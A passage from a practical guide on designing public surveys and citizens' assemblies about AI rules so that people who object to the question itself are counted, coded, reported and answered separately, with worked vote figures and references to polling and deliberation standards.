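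One-to-one interviews suit this purpose because no other participant can sway the person. An interviewer could ask opponents of AI to read the draft aloud and say which answer they would give, or where they would give up. The organisers can use their own words in the list of reasons. Frey and Pirscher's list had no option for people who couldn't afford to pay more, and a few interviews might have revealed the gap.

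Testing should remove confusion without disguising the real decision. Johnston and colleagues warn against choosing a payment method just because test participants like it, since it may be unrealistic. Similarly, if people object to the company behind a survey, the organisers should not hide its name. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), forbids misleading claims about who is sponsoring a survey or why.

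An assembly also has to include objectors. Involve suggests selecting members by attitude, where relevant, as well as by traits such as age. If a survey found that 30% of residents opposed any government use of AI, an assembly of 40 would reserve 12 places for them. Reserving places corrects for opponents accepting the invitation less often than other people, but those who accept may be milder than those who decline.

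### 3. Separate objections from other ways of not choosing

A question about two draft rules should offer five answers:

- Rule A
- Rule B
- None of these
- I don't know
- I object to the question

Everyone should then see the same follow-up questions, including people who chose a rule. One asks for their main reason, with a list and a box for their own words, and another asks whether they object to any part of the original question. Rankin and Robinson recommend asking all respondents questions that detect protest. The German survey on farm animals supports this, because a follow-up only for refusers would have missed most of the objectors.

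People should also be able to answer a question and object to its premise at the same time. Some valuation surveys let people say they support a project but would not pay for it. In an AI survey, someone could pick rule A and also tick "but a company should not decide this".

The organisers should then ask objectors an optional question about which rule they would prefer if the system existed anyway, and state beside it that answering does not mean they approve of the system.

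Johnston and colleagues are less keen on letting people decline, and write that a valuation question need not always have a separate "no answer" option. One reason is that people may use it to avoid the effort of choosing. The second is that several studies found similar results with and without it, because people who would have declined tend to vote "no" when they can't. The second reason doesn't apply to a choice between two chatbot rules, because neither rule is equivalent to voting "no". When Bigman and Gray added equal treatment as an option in their questions about driverless cars, it became the most common answer to nearly all of them.

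Johnston and colleagues accept that ethics may require letting people decline to answer questions on sensitive topics, such as a heated local dispute. AAPOR holds that people may decline to answer any question. A forced choice that people can avoid only by quitting the survey fits this principle badly.

A single "no answer" button would not be enough. Johnston and colleagues list five reasons someone might be unable to decide: they need more time, have no opinion, waver, like both options equally or don't understand the choice. None of these is an objection to the question, so an analyst who saw only "no answer" could easily mistake objectors for undecided people.

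### 4. Fix the coding rule before reading the answers

Before seeing the data, the organisers should write down which reasons count as objections, what happens to comments that fit no category, and which results they will publish. Researchers disagree about how to code even a simple reason such as "I can't afford it", so organisers who write the rules afterwards can choose the ones that give the result they prefer.

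Johnston and colleagues found no agreed method for identifying protests. They ask researchers to be open about their method and, when protests are common enough to matter, to test how much it affects the results. They also mention a proposal that researchers publicly archive their analysis plan before they see the data. An organiser could still try other codings later, but readers would know which one was planned.

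Two people should code the comments independently, with an "unclear" category for comments they can't place. The AAPOR code doesn't require two coders, but it does require researchers to disclose how many there were, whether they measured agreement between them, and what they found. If AI did any of the coding, researchers must also disclose how people checked it. It would be sensible to use coders who don't work for the developer, because some comments will be complaints about the developer, although no study cited here has tested whether employees code such comments differently.

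### 5. Publish all the counts and more than one result

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to choose between two rules. Rule A gets 492 votes, rule B gets 328, and 180 people object to the question. For simplicity, nobody answers "none of these" or "don't know". Then 120 of the objectors answer the optional question about which rule they would prefer if the system existed anyway. Of these, 36 pick A and 84 pick B.

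| How the developer treats the objectors | Calculation | Share for rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 492 ÷ 820 | 60% |
| Keeps them in the total, with no vote for either rule | 492 ÷ 1,000 | 49.2% |
| Allows for any preference they might have | 492 to 672 ÷ 1,000 | 49.2% to 67.2% |
| Adds the 120 optional answers | 528 ÷ 940 | 56.2% |
| Adds them and allows for any preference among the other 60 | 528 to 588 ÷ 1,000 | 52.8% to 58.8% |

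Without the optional answers, the developer can't even be sure that more participants prefer A than B, because B would win by 508 to 492 if all 180 objectors preferred it. With the optional answers, A has at least 528 supporters and B has at most 472, whatever the 60 objectors who didn't answer think. So most participants would prefer A to B if the system existed, provided that the 120 who answered did so sincerely.

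The developer still can't say that most participants chose A and accepted the question, because at most 492 did, and some of them may also have ticked an objection. The 60% figure is accurate for the people who chose a rule at first, but too high as an estimate for everyone, since A's share would be only 58.8% even if all of the last 60 preferred it.

Claims about the public need more caution than claims about the 1,000 participants. If the participants were a random sample, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the lower limit of 52.8% among them could mean just under half of the public. If they were online volunteers, AAPOR would not let the developer quote a margin of error without explaining the statistical model behind it.

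The published counts should also include people who left early. Suppose another 250 people opened the survey, read the heading and closed the page. If we assume nothing about their preferences, A's share of all 1,250 people could be anywhere from 42.2% to 67%, so its majority would no longer be certain.

Pollsters already publish several versions of the response rate. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) gives six formulas for it, from the lowest result to the highest, and calls for a full account of what happened to everyone in the sample. But the categories used in that account describe whole interviews. Someone who answers everything except the main question could count as a complete interview under one permitted definition and a partial interview under another. A pollster could therefore follow the standard without reporting how many people objected to the main question.

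After publication, the AAPOR code also requires researchers to correct factual distortions of their results, including those made by clients. If the developer's press office announced that "60% of the public want rule A", the polling company would have to correct it publicly.

Assemblies need a different safeguard if they set a high threshold for recommendations. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends requiring 75% to 80% support for a proposal to enter the final report. In an assembly of 40, a call to stop using AI could have 29 supporters and still be left out. Involve provides for a minority report "where relevant", which surely covers a rejection of the premise. DemocracyNext also allows voting by a show of hands, but a private vote would be better on this question because people may not want to tell their hosts that the whole event was a mistake.

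### 6. Send each objection to someone who can act on it

The table divides the 180 objectors by their main reason, again with invented numbers.

| Main reason | People | Who should receive it | What they should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| These values are not for trading off | 21 | The drafters of the rules | Whether a rule should have no exceptions |
| A human being should do this task | 34 | Whoever decides where the system is used | Whether to withdraw it from the task |
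| Nobody should build this system | 62 | Whoever approves its development and release, and lawmakers | Whether to go ahead |
| This company should not set the rules | 48 | The organisers and an independent overseer | Who should ask and decide instead |
| Unclear | 15 | Nobody yet | Nothing, but the count stays in the report |

People who answer "none of these" are usually rejecting the drafts, so their comments should go to the drafters too.

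This division is a judgement made for a practical purpose. The people who write a chatbot's rules usually can't cancel the chatbot, so if they receive 62 demands to cancel it, they will probably dismiss them as irrelevant. If the organisers assess the objections from the 48 people who object to the company, they would be judging their own right to ask. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* describes an oversight group, run by a university for example, that steps in when members and the authority behind an assembly disagree. A similar group could read the objections to a company's survey.

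In online statement voting, moderators may delete an objection before anyone counts it, so they should move out-of-scope statements to a separate public list where people can still vote on them. The moderators of the risk exercise with OpenAI could have done this with the statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI. That would have kept the list of rules usable and let OpenAI learn how many people agreed with the objection.

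### 7. Reply with reasons

DemocracyNext's guide to assemblies, *After the Assembly*, says the authority should state publicly which recommendations it will carry out, which it won't, and why. It should then report on progress after three months and every six months after that. But read literally, this covers only recommendations, and an objection with less than 75% support never becomes one, so the authority doesn't have to answer the objectors.

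Objectors should get one anyway. They are not entitled to win, but they are owed reasons, as the parents in Lewiston were.

A useful reply would tell objectors how many people shared their view, who considered it, what that person decided and why. It would also state what could change the decision. For example:

"Sixty-two of 1,000 participants said nobody should build this system. Our board discussed this in May and decided to continue, for the reasons below. We will stop if the system fails either of the two safety tests described here. We have sent your comments to the legislature, which has the power to stop us."

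Many objectors would find this unsatisfying, but they could check it and argue with it. A developer would also learn something important if it tried to write down its reasons for continuing and couldn't.

Guidance specific to AI may soon cover some of this. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public involvement in AI governance, was still designing, with outside help, a toolkit for community assemblies.

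### What the procedure costs

If the extra questions take each of 1,000 people one more minute, they add about 17 hours in total, and tired people give worse answers. Johnston and colleagues advise deciding in advance on a specific purpose for every supporting question. Two coders who each spend half a minute on each of 1,000 comments will also need about 17 hours between them.

Careless people can also use the objection button to avoid the question. Asking everyone the same follow-up questions reduces the temptation, because objecting then saves little time. The organisers can also report how many objectors gave no reason. They should not delete these responses, since someone who thinks the survey is illegitimate may not want to explain why.

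Fewer people will choose between the rules. With 820 choices instead of 1,000, the margin of error on a 60% result grows from about 3.0 to 3.4 percentage points. To get 1,000 choices, the developer would have to recruit about 1,220 people. The loss is smaller than it appears, because 180 of the 1,000 answers to a forced choice would have come from people who objected to choosing.

A small organisation may not be able to afford focus groups, two coders and an independent overseer. It can still add an objection button, ask for a reason, publish the number of objections and write a reply.
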